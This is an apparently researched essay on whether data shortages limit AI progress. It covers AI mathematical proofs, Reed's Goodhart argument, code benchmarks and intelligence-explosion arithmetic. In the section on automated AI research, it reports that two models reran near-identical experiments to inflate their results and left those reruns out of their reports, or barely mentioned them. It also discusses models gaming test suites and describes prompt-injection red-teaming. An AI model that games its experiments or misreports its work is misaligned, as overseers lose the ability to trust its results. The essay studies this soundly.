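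According to the same analysis, 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, during the wave of AI results. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most resolved in a single year was four. Frequent mention is an imperfect sign of importance, but a different ranking seems unlikely to make a change this large disappear.

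### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the full Riemann hypothesis after about six weeks' work with an internal version of Claude. The hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that a group of forecasters with strong track records had given only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of these problems by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis.

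Alpöge says he chose to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting and found the right place to try the combination in the real problem. He says Claude then supplied much of the technical argument, including parts in areas where he has little expertise. For example, to handle a sum of *X* terms, Claude suggested chaining together about √*X* copies of a certain construction, so a sum of a million terms would need a chain of about 1,000. Alpöge expects that suggestion alone to astonish other mathematicians.

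The proof derives from an older human argument by Stepanov that settles a version of the hypothesis for a different kind of mathematical object. Alpöge also writes that he recognised a form of Stepanov's method in an argument OpenAI had released. So one company's AI mathematics had become data that a person and another company's model could build on within weeks.

The result is 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. The day after the announcement, members of the Lean community confirmed that the code proves the hypothesis without unproven assumptions, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools compared its statement of the hypothesis with the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and several separate checkers went through the steps.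 No one, including Alpöge, fully understands the proof yet. Without an automatic checker, mathematicians might have needed years to find out whether it was right.

### Which claim do these results support?

These results are strong evidence against the prior-data claim, at least in mathematics. Nobody had a library of superhuman proofs to train these models on. One possible exception is Navier–Stokes, where a mathematician working on a rival proof suggested that OpenAI's model may have drawn on his unpublished work. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI denies this. Even if he were right, his work wouldn't explain hundreds of other results.

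The other two claims are harder to choose between, because OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed very little about how they trained the models. OpenAI published its prompts and condensed summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the October problems, and it hasn't released the model's failures. Both companies' models went through a lot of training after pretraining, and reinforcement learning with verifiers has been a standard part of such training since 2025. But outsiders can't tell how much of the models' mathematical ability came from reinforcement learning and how much came from better pretraining.

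The models wrote their proof of the local smoothing conjecture on 18 October and translated it into Lean the next day, so Lean apparently confirmed a finished proof and didn't guide the search for it. This slightly supports the reasoning claim. The models may still have learned to reason so well by practising on problems with checkable answers. If so, outside correction explains how they gained the ability that they then used to reason over existing data.

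The computer scientist Amnon Shashua is among those who see a closer parallel with self-play, and he calls 2026 an "AlphaGo Zero moment" for mathematics. In Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence*, he points to Claude's proof of Valiant's hypothesis, a 1979 conjecture about the limits of computation. He thinks no human mathematician would have tried the tools that the proof used. The comparison fits how strange some of the results are better than it fits how the models came to produce them. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules of Go, whereas these models started with nearly everything that mathematicians had written, and Sauer could recognise his own trick in the output.

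### Curves that AI hasn't mastered

Even in mathematics, an excellent checker doesn't guarantee rapid progress. An elliptic curve is an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2. One solution is *x* = 3 and *y* = 5, because 25 = 27 − 2. A standard method turns this solution into another, *x* = 129/100 and *y* = 383/1000, and then into infinitely many more. The curve's rank is the number of independent solutions needed to produce all the others this way, which is 1 for this curve.

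Curves of high rank are very rare. *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026), from Quanta Magazine, describes the recent search for them. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32. The searches relied on a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006.

A computer can easily check that a set of solutions fits the curve and that the solutions are independent, so checking wasn't the obstacle. The searches found better examples with an existing method, but nobody has settled the main question of whether ranks can grow without limit. Further records can't settle it, because a curve of rank 32 shows only that any limit is at least 32. Someone has to find a new argument, and a checker that returns only "right" or "wrong" gives a model little help until the model has an argument to check.

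### Sutton's three steps

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argues that the loop matters because discovery needs a supply of new ideas (variation), a way to find out which are good (evaluation), and a way to build on the good ones (selective retention). Evolution and science both work this way. Ordinary generative AI produces plenty of variation, but without evaluation a good new idea gets lost among the bad ones (The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*).

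Today's language models already work inside such loops. A coding agent runs its program and checks whether it fails, and a mathematical agent can submit its proof to Lean for checking. Sutton largely accepts this objection. He counts AlphaZero, DeepMind's theorem-prover AlphaProof and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code among the systems capable of real discovery, because each has some way of evaluating its output. His criticism therefore applies to models that only imitate, and mostly doesn't apply to the systems that produced the mathematics of 2026.

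Sutton's other objection does apply to them. In a lecture at MIT in May 2026, he argued that an intelligent agent must keep learning while people use it, and he regards large-scale pretraining as a "dead end" for superintelligence (The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026)). A language model's weights normally stay fixed after release. In *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) likewise predicts that learning from experience will be much more powerful than learning from human data, because experience keeps supplying new knowledge. His proposed alternative, OaK, is a design in which an agent sets its own sub-problems and keeps learning from them. But he acknowledges he can't yet show it working at scale, because neural networks still tend to lose old knowledge, or the ability to learn, as they take in new material.

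The mathematical results suggest that new knowledge doesn't have to be stored in a model's weights. Four other papers in OpenAI's October release cite the new result on the zeta function, and the solution to another famous problem relies on two other results from the same release. A model can use a theorem from a file, much as a mathematician uses one from a journal. This may work less well for skills that are hard to write down, such as judging which approach is worth trying, and Sutton's case for continual learning is stronger for those skills.

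People disagree about how far the loop reaches beyond mathematics. Eliezer Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including the work of improving AI (quoted by thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Understanding AI raises the possibility that the skill won't carry far beyond mathematics and code, so a model could solve the hardest problems in number theory and still struggle to plan a wedding. Both predictions can be right, because Yudkowsky's covers only work that can be tested, and a couple can't test wedding plans by trying thousands of them.

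## Which skills and discoveries need data that nobody has yet?

Much valuable work resembles planning a wedding more than proving a theorem. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, builds a general argument on how hard such work is to practise. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy group GovAI, supposes that AI will automate AI research. He doubts that a datacenter full of automated researchers, with little contact with the rest of the economy, could then quickly learn to cure Alzheimer's disease or run a large company. His argument goes roughly like this:

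1. An AI gets good at most things only by practising them.
2. For most kinds of work, AI companies have plenty of writing about the work but few records of anyone doing it.
3. Learning more from each example doesn't help where there are no examples.
4. Simulations can't fill the gap. An AI can't tell whether it is improving at a task it doesn't yet understand, and some of the data depend on what customers, voters or rivals will do, which nobody knows until they do it.
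5. The missing data will therefore come only from using AI throughout the economy, or from AI companies building parts of that economy themselves.

Reed doesn't think superintelligence is impossible. He expects it to come from a long grind of putting AI to work and collecting the results.

### Does every skill need its own practice?

As evidence for the first step, Reed cites how uneven today's models are. They can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but aren't close to being able to practise law. He also points to how companies build reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises and receives a score. At Mechanize, which makes them, one engineer spends a week on an environment that corrects a single failing in a leading model. If skills carried over easily between tasks, companies would have little reason to pay for this piecemeal work.

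Some skills carry over from one subject to another. In the Absolute Zero experiment, practice on programming puzzles improved a model's mathematics more than its programming. But both subjects benefit from careful step-by-step reasoning, so the result is little evidence of whether such practice would help a model negotiate a contract.

### Reading about a job and doing it

The card game Dominion illustrates the second step. The internet has a lot of strategy advice for it, and Claude can write persuasively about the game, but Reed says Claude doesn't play it very well. He compares training on such advice to teaching AlphaZero from chess commentary instead of chess games.

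Code is the main exception, because a program in a public archive is the work itself. A published proof is likewise a finished piece of mathematics, and AI's great successes of 2026 were in that field. In *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue calls the internet a one-time subsidy to AI and observes that systems do worst where data are private, expensive, undigitised or missing. Reed asks how well AI would write code today if the internet had never existed. He guesses that reaching its current ability would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and he thinks most other kinds of work are now where code would have been without the internet.

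Models can learn more from text about a task than Reed's comparison suggests. Language models that had only read about experiments beat neuroscientists at recognising real results. Running the laboratory, though, would take skills that abstracts don't describe.

### When there is no data at all

If two AIs that know nothing about traffic law practise driving together in a simulator, they will learn to keep to the same side of the road, but they may settle on the left. However long they practise, they can't find out that French drivers keep right, which they could learn by watching a French road for a minute.

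This example supports Reed's third step, because no learner can extract a fact from data that don't contain it. He also doubts that AI companies have made learning much more efficient. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise suggests that most of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better data. But the example also shows that an efficient learner might need very little data once it can make observations.

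In Forethought's detailed version of this reply, if 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore head cameras for four months, they would produce about 330 years of experience for each job (1,000 × 4/12). That would be ample for an AI that learned as efficiently as a person. A teenager needs only about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, according to *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer. For knowledge specific to one position, such as which supplier always delivers late, the AI would have to shadow the person in that position, as an apprentice does.

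Reed told Transformer that progress would be slow even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work. He suspects that it would take months to collect enough data to begin, that the first attempt would fail, and that developers would then have to learn how to use this new kind of data. Recordings also leave out what would have happened otherwise. For example, they show how the other side responded to a negotiator's offer, but not how they would have responded to a different one.

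Companies may also refuse to share their records because competitors could end up using an AI trained on that data. Forethought notes that the best sales pitch for business AI today is a promise never to train on the customer's data. It expects AI companies to offer more money than the secrets are worth to their owner, or to train a separate model that only the owner can use. The second option would be easier to agree on, but progress would be slower because nothing learned at one firm would help at the next.

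### Do learning methods transfer?

No AI can yet learn a job from 330 years of recordings, let alone from 20 hours of practice. Forethought expects automated researchers to invent one that can, working inside a datacenter on digital tasks. Reed objects that these researchers couldn't tell which of two learning methods was better without a varied set of real problems to try them on, like the one evolution had.

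Forethought answers by distinguishing a trained network from the method that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's training method works for both games. Engineers designed the transformer for text, but it also works for images, sound and controlling robots. Human brains evolved for life on the savanna but can learn string theory. Automated researchers could therefore develop a method on code and mathematics, then test it on the computer game World of Warcraft, specialist accounting software and badly designed government IT systems. If it worked on all of those, it would probably work in an ordinary office too.

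This is a good answer to the claim that datacenter methods can't transfer at all, but its examples are weaker evidence of transfer than they seem. Chess and Go both have exact rules and a clear result within minutes or hours. The human brain transferred in the opposite direction, since it evolved among accidents, delays and other people, and only later turned to abstract work. The breakthrough in protein research came from a network whose designers had built in a good deal of knowledge about proteins. Forethought's plan does include trying the method on a few real-world tasks along the way, which would give some warning if it didn't transfer.

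### Code that passes the tests

The title of Reed's essay refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. If a school pays teachers according to exam results, the results will improve, but partly because teachers spend more time on past papers. Reed fears that AI systems that improve themselves using tests in a datacenter would score ever higher without becoming much more useful outside it.

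As evidence, Reed says that human maintainers, who decide which changes go into a software project, would reject almost half of the AI-written code that automatic graders accept. The figure comes from METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a program, and SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real requests for such changes. Reed calls the graders AI, but they are ordinary test suites.

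METR, which evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The changes came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and covered 95 requests in three projects. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided every approval rate by 68%, so a model scored 50% if the maintainers approved 34% of its changes. On this scale, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

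Some of the rejected code was just untidy, but some broke other parts of the program or didn't solve the problem. The models had one attempt each and no chance to respond to criticism, so METR doesn't conclude that they were unable to write acceptable code.

METR found that the share of code that maintainers accept rose along with test scores, though by about 10 points a year less. METR considers the evidence for even this difference weak. When it counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4 points, with a margin of error much larger than that. These figures don't show Reed's further claim, that test scores can rise without any rise in the share of code that maintainers accept.

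A simple calculation shows why an imperfect test can still drive real progress. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and a random error, both of which follow bell curves. Then, measuring everything from the average,

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)]

where Var is the variance. If quality and error vary equally, code that scores 10 points above average is really about 5 points better. Half of the apparent gain is an illusion, but half is real. The danger is greater if training teaches the model to exploit whatever the tests overlook, because the errors are then no longer random.

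### Turning a maintainer's taste into a test

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has tried to make the tests stricter. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks written by maintainers of 36 well-known projects. The maintainers listed the faults that would make them reject a change outright, and any change with one of these faults scores zero. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks.

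One task was to write a new function that would print every warning in a program. Claude used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines the old way. The result looks the same on the screen, so it would pass an ordinary test. But if someone later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of that warning would go to the file.

Cognition has since replaced that version of the benchmark on its public leaderboard, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Models have improved quickly by the standards of experienced engineers. In Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026), models had to rewrite part of a shared document editor that kept crashing. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 63, and Claude Fable 5 later scored 91. Two senior engineers scored 89 and 96. The test covers a single codebase, so it can't show how the models would do elsewhere,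 but it suggests that those standards aren't out of reach.

Human approval is an imperfect measure. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 accepted changes that coding agents had written to make software faster. Only 18 delivered the improvement, and 9 made no significant difference or made things worse. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company where AI's share of code changes grew to about 90%. The share of changes accepted and the share later reversed both stayed fairly stable, but automated review had replaced some of the human review, and people were approving many more changes without comment. Goodhart's law can therefore affect signals from real use as well as those from a datacenter.

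Some faults in code appear only after a project has accepted it. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) tracked code that popular projects accepted in 2025. Within 30 days, 3.7% of changes by AI agents needed a confirmed fix, compared with 2.3% of changes by people. Within the same project, the odds of needing such a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes.

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, looked for delayed faults by removing working functions from real programs and having a model rewrite them. They then asked the model to make a further change to both its own version and the human original. Models from 2025 usually did worse when they built on their own code, by as much as 13.1 percentage points. The failures were more closely related to small differences in how the code handled errors and unexpected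 input than to standard measures of complexity, which generally didn't explain them.

This experiment also weakens Reed's case in one respect, because it runs entirely on a computer yet detects a problem that normally emerges over months of use. An AI company could reward a model for writing code that other models can easily extend, without releasing anything to customers.

### A shortage of experts

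FrontierCode shows that some expert judgment can become an automatic check, but its 150 tasks took at least 6,000 hours of expert time, based on Cognition's minimum of 40 hours per task. That is about three years of full-time work for one person.

Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training environments for several leading AI developers, describes the same difficulty. One of its projects trains models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. Designing realistic attacks takes experienced red-teamers, people who break into systems to find their weaknesses. McIntyre told Transformer that there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire". Recording experts at work doesn't solve the problem yet, because the recordings are too unstructured for current training methods. McIntyre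 warns that companies that try to build environments too quickly will "just produce slop".

McIntyre sells environments, so he has some reason to stress how hard they are to make, but the hours spent making FrontierCode support his claim. AI may ease the shortage more for some skills than others. Cognition already uses Devin to look for ways to cheat the company's grading, and a program can often tell whether an attack on a model succeeded, so a model could practise red-teaming by itself. It would be much harder to replace an expert whose judgments nobody can check automatically, such as a doctor deciding whether a patient is well enough to go home.

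### What customers and rivals will do

The last part of Reed's fourth step comes from economics. Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could know what an economy should produce, because the necessary knowledge is spread among millions of people and is revealed only by what they buy and sell. Reed applies this argument to simulations. People haven't yet responded to a product that doesn't exist, so even a perfect record of the past would contain no data on how they will respond.

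Reed has a similar experience with the board game Twilight Imperium. He spends weeks planning each 12-hour game, and the other players make his plan useless within about five minutes.

Existing data give some indication of how people will react. GPT-4 forecast the results of survey experiments about as well as people did. But people don't spend money when they answer a survey, and their answers don't show how competitors would respond to a new product. GPT-4 also tended to overestimate effects, which would be expensive for a business.

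Human companies face the same ignorance, though, and some do much better than others. To be superhuman at business, an AI would only have to handle uncertainty better than people do. Poker programs have beaten top professionals without seeing their opponents' cards, but they had exact rules to practise with, which a company entering a new market doesn't have. Reed's point is therefore still a reason to expect slow learning, but it is less convincing as a reason to think that an AI needs complete data to outperform people.

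### Simulations against the laboratory

In biology, computers already replace some experiments. BindCraft's protein designs work in the laboratory often enough that its users can test a handful instead of thousands.

AlphaFold 3's rankings of finished designs, however, did not predict well which ones would bind. The two results may be compatible if a structure predictor is good at steering a search away from hopeless designs but bad at choosing among plausible-looking ones. A model trained on its rankings of plausible-looking designs would learn little about real binding.

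Sceptics described in Transformer argue that an AI must understand a messy setting before it can simulate it accurately, but needs data from the setting to understand it. Even a rough simulation can help, though, by showing which measurement would improve it most. Biologists could then make that measurement, correct the simulation and repeat the process as fast as laboratory work allows.

### Why self-driving cars took so long

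Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use self-driving cars as their example of slow learning. According to Transformer, they see the cars' development as much like AlphaZero's, in that the system acts, observes the result and improves. AlphaZero mastered chess in hours, but self-driving cars have taken decades because safety and other practical constraints limit how fast each round of learning can go.

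The slow approach eventually worked. Waymo opened its driverless taxis to the public around Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded to several other American cities. But its cars needed far more driving data than a teenager does, so a more efficient learning method might have needed much less.

Even if a company's self-driving cars drove perfectly, it would need a lot of driving data to show that they were safe. The United States has somewhat more than one road death per 100 million miles driven. A fleet that averaged exactly one death per 100 million miles would still have a 5% chance of driving 300 million miles without a death, because e⁻³ ≈ 0.05. The company would therefore need about 300 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its cars were safer than that. If each car drove 50,000 miles a year, this would take 60 years with 100 cars, or one year with 6,000.

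The arithmetic supports Reed's emphasis on deployment, since a company with more cars on the road learns sooner. It also shows that an AI can have a skill before anyone has enough evidence to confirm it. The cars might be safe from the first day, but neither the company nor a regulator could know that from deaths alone. Both could find out sooner from crashes and near misses, which are far more common, provided those predict deaths.

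### Experiments that take sixty years

Adding cars shortens the wait because many of them can drive at once. Other experiments take the same time however many copies run. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggests asking how much an extra unit of intelligence achieves when everything else stays the same, as an economist might ask about an extra worker on a farm of fixed size. The answer depends on what else limits progress. Cells take time to grow, some data don't exist, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and people have laws and habits that slow things down. Physics also sets limits that no intelligence can remove.

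Amodei nevertheless expects AI to make 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in biology within a decade, as Reed notes. But he accepts that some experiments have to happen one after another. Transformer gives the example of drugs against ageing, where an AI might have to wait 60 years to learn which ones work.

A better reasoner could often reduce the number of experiments, even when it can't make any one of them faster. Suppose that only one of 1,000 compounds has an effect, and that each test takes a year. Testing them one at a time could take centuries. A better reasoner could number the compounds in binary, which takes ten digits, and prepare ten mixtures. The first mixture contains every compound whose first digit is 1, the second every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. If only the first and fourth mixtures have an effect, the compound's number is 1001000000, or 576. This takes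 ten tests instead of up to a thousand, and they can all run at the same time. But it works only if the compounds don't interfere with one another, and the answer still takes a year.

Researchers may also be able to ask a question that can be answered sooner. A trial of an ageing drug, for example, could enrol older people instead of 20-year-olds. If 2% of them would die each year without the drug, and the drug cuts that rate by a fifth, then after five years about 9.6% of the people without the drug will have died, compared with 7.7% of those taking it. A trial of roughly 7,200 people, half of them on the drug, would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

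A reasoner might get an answer even sooner by finding an early sign in the blood that reliably predicts survival, and old medical records might contain enough evidence to identify one. But a five-year trial in older people can't show what happens to someone who takes the drug from the age of 30. The drug might add decades to their life or cause a disease that takes 40 years to appear.

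## How much would a shortage of data slow progress beyond human level?

AI research can move much faster than a trial of an ageing drug, because most of its experiments run on computers. If AI systems took over this research, each generation could help build a better one, and progress might accelerate even without many new chips. Forecasters call this a software intelligence explosion. Forethought examined whether shortages of data might prevent one, and concluded that they would slow the explosion but not stop progress from accelerating.

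In Forethought's account, the explosion starts roughly when a company's AI systems alone could make as much research progress as its human researchers could without modern AI. People and AI have different strengths, so together they might do ten times as much thinking as the people alone. If thinking and computing power contribute equally to research, software would then improve about three times as fast (√10).

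Forethought's estimate covers only the delay after that point, but a shortage of data could also make that point much harder to reach. Models have plenty of code to learn from, but few examples of good judgment about which research to pursue. If practice on one research task helps little with others, companies may have to record their researchers at work or build separate exercises for each part of the job.

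### Above the human-quality ceiling

Developers have so far improved their data mostly by bringing more of it close to the human-quality ceiling, the best that experts and their work can provide. They throw out bad web pages, pay experts for demonstrations, and have models rebuild complicated software. In each case, somebody has already done the hard part, just as the original program already shows what the rebuilt one should do.

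Beyond human level, there are no human examples to copy. An AI could think for a long time about how to design an experiment, and its successor could then train on the design and learn to produce similar ones quickly. But the thinking uses computing power that developers also need for other things, so Forethought expects each improvement in the data to take more effort than the last.

It argues that improvement probably won't stop, because people can often set a hard problem and check the answer without being able to solve it. Human experts already build training exercises of this kind, and a model that succeeds at one produces an example from above the human ceiling. The slowdown may also be small if progress hasn't already slowed in the many fields where the data have been getting closer to that ceiling for years.

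### The paradigm tax

An AI that invented better techniques would also make its own training data out of date. Today's models learned about the transformer from the original paper and millions of tutorials, discussions and programs. They need that much material because they learn inefficiently. Forethought estimates that they train on 100,000 to a million times as much text as a person processes in a lifetime.

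If an AI invented a replacement for the transformer, the next model might train on only a handful of AI-written papers about the new design. That model could match human researchers at using the transformer but fall behind them with the new design. Forethought calls this loss of ability the paradigm tax.

A company could make up for a shortage of data on a new technique by having AI write a large and varied set of tutorials and worked examples, although models often learn less from AI-written text than from human text. It could also keep to familiar techniques, but then it would miss better ones. The problem should fade once models learn as efficiently as people do. AI might eventually have an advantage with brand-new techniques, because no person would have years of experience with them, and thousands of copies of a model could practise them at once.

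### Is the handicap the same at every step?

Forethought would be surprised if data shortages made the whole intelligence explosion take more than twice as long. In its example, AI with no shortage of data would take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. A shortage lengthens these steps to six months and a month and a half. The second step still takes a quarter as long as the first, so progress speeds up by the same factor.

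Its reasoning is that neither step can draw on a stock of better human data, so the lack of one slows both equally. The conclusion would change if the handicap grew from step to step. To illustrate this with made-up numbers, suppose the first step takes 12 months without any shortage, and each later step takes half as long as the one before:

| Handicap from data | Step 1 (months) | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | All steps together |
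|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 24 |
| Each step takes 50% longer | 18 | 9 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 36 |
| The 50% compounds at each step | 18 | 13.5 | 10.1 | 7.6 | 72 |
| The burden grows 2.2-fold at each step | 26.4 | 29 | 31.9 | 35.1 | no limit |

The last column adds up an endless series of steps. In general, if each step would otherwise take a fraction *q* of the time of the one before, and the burden grows by a factor *g* at each step, then

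total time = first step / (1 − *q* × *g*)

as long as *q* × *g* is less than 1. Here *q* is one half, so progress stops accelerating once the burden doubles at each step, and slows down if it more than doubles. Just below that point, small changes matter a great deal. With *g* at 1.5 the total is six years, and with *g* at 1.9 it is 38.

Genewein and colleagues call the accelerating kind of growth hyperbolic, because in theory it reaches infinity in a finite time. They expect physical and other limits to bend the curve into an S shape long before then, but nobody knows when.

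Forethought gives a good reason to think that losing the stock of human data is a constant handicap, but making better data from scratch may still get harder. In mathematics the difficulty might stay the same, because a proof checker can handle much harder theorems with little extra computation. In AI research, the only way to check a new training method may be to train a model with it. If better systems need larger training runs, each check will take more compute than the last.

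A shortage of data could also matter less than this. If improving data gets gradually harder as AI approaches human level, that difficulty has already slowed recent progress, and progress beyond human level could accelerate more than the past trend implies. Forethought thinks a sudden change at human level is more likely, because copying what experts know is quite different from creating something better.

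### A cost that grows with the square of capability

In Dearnaley's calculation, the computing power needed to produce a new corpus rises with the square of capability. If capability doubles at each step, each corpus takes four times as much computation as the last. Effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more and faster chips, must then grow more than fourfold per step for each corpus to take less time than the last. To halve the time at every step, it must grow eightfold.

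Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power grows about tenfold a year. They multiply yearly gains of 1.5 times from better chips, 2.5 times from higher spending and 3 times from better algorithms to get 11.25, then round down. In a software intelligence explosion, only the algorithms improve quickly. If capability doubled in a year while algorithms improved threefold, the next corpus would take a third longer to produce than the last. For each corpus to take less time than the last, AI researchers would have to speed up algorithmic progress considerably, which is what an explosion would involve.

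If generating data takes more and more computing power, the effect may seem small at first. According to Transformer, some guesses put data generation at around 20% of AI companies' computing power. If the amount needed doubled and a company bought no new chips, the share left for everything else would fall from 80% to 60%. A second doubling would leave 20%, and a third would require more computing power than the company has. Better software would offset some or all of this, so the outcome depends on whether software improves faster than the need for computing power grows.

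Forethought avoids Dearnaley's conclusion by denying that the amount of data has to grow. It argues that software progress means getting the same ability from less computing power and data, and that researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments. This reply is reasonable if better systems need better examples rather than more of them, but the two sides disagree about that.

Limited computing power poses a related problem. Some algorithms help large models much more than small ones, so a company with a fixed number of chips might never find out how good they are. Forethought conceded in its report that this could block an intelligence explosion altogether. Its researcher Tom Davidson has since looked at the problem more closely in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026). He concludes that the effect is probably small, though this depends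 on a guess about how AI companies measure their progress.

### Could AI make the missing data?

Genewein and colleagues consider running out of good data a possible obstacle, but think developers may get past it fairly smoothly by training models on the results of their own actions in simulations and the real world. They also say an AI could improve its successors by selecting or writing better training data, without inventing a new algorithm. They think this is plausibly already happening with models that reason at length.

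Past progress has depended heavily on better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using public training methods and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the computing power needed to reach a given performance by a factor of 12, while better model designs and training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent. If both continued at their average rates, the computing power needed would halve about every 13 months, but if data stopped improving, it would halve only about every 38 months.

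These figures may not apply to commercial models, which are far larger and may depend less on carefully chosen text. The comparison also leaves out a benefit of new designs, which have made much larger training runs possible. But forecasts of an intelligence explosion extrapolate from past gains in efficiency. If most of those gains came from collecting and filtering human text, the trend may not continue once that text runs out.

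However, automated researchers might be well suited to improving data. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that people could have found many past improvements by trial and error, training a model on each version of a dataset and comparing the results. Automated researchers could run such comparisons around the clock. Patel and Han didn't test whether AI-written text can replace new human text, which developers would need it to do if they had already gotten all they could from the internet.

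### Can AI do AI research yet?

Forethought expects AI to invent methods that learn from much less data, and Epoch AI has tested whether today's models can invent a training method at all. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours on specialised chips to try to improve on a strong existing method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method people recently invented in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had internet access or had seen the paper that introduced SDPO.

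Sol's method produced 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared results after similar training times, it produced 15%, and even that seemed to come from methods Sol had already learned. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

Both models reran almost identical experiments so that chance would make their methods look better. If someone trains a model 20 times with a useless method and keeps the best score, that score will be nearly two standard deviations above the average by luck alone. Fable 5 barely mentioned the reruns in its report, and Sol left them out. Such reports harm research, and they also make bad self-generated training data, because a later model would learn from them that useless methods work.

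Newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the method, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch gave it the paper. This is the closest thing to a direct test of the paradigm tax, and it suggests that a written description of a new technique isn't enough for these models to use it well. But it covers only one technique, and the models may simply be poor at running experiments.

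In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions whose answers were unpublished. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally studied the questions rejected both results. One would expect this if models have learned from a great deal of code and very few records of research judgment, but two questions are too few to rule out other explanations.

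AI does better at small improvements to known methods. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible, and they have cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. By April 2026, AI agents had received credit for four recent contributions, according to METR (2026).

METR later gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5% faster. People spend very roughly $2,500 on each 1%, so a 1.5% gain would have cost them around $3,750. The contest allows changes only to the training method, so it tests whether AI can improve algorithms, not whether it can make better data. Some of the relevant ideas may also have been in the models' own training data.

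### What falling prediction errors show

OpenAI's record of how well its models predict the company's own code shows rapid recent progress in pretraining. In the METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a line with one bend to the published results, leaving out a model that OpenAI uses only internally. The average error fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

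OpenAI expects further transformative abilities to appear when the error falls to 0.68 to 0.70. Its first groundbreaking mathematics came at an error of 0.76. Getting from there to the expected range would take about five or six months at the new rate, compared with roughly three years at the old one.

A shortage of text might partly explain the slow progress before 2026. If so, OpenAI overcame it, but the record doesn't show how, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed how its training data changed. *gw's Shortform* (2026) suggests that OpenAI fixed long-standing problems with large training runs, then applied two years of human research and computing power it had been unable to use. If that is right, the sudden fall came partly from using up this backlog, and the new rate may not last.

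The bend could also be partly an artefact of measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this concern, according to thezvi, who thinks it is unlikely to explain the bend. Developers can generate more code and run it to see whether it works, so faster progress at predicting code doesn't show that they have found a substitute for scarce data in medicine or business.

Prediction error also misses what models learn from reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, points out. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own record in response to OpenAI's. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives these figures from the article for four OpenAI models, with a general capability index that Anthropic uses:

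| Model | Average prediction error | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
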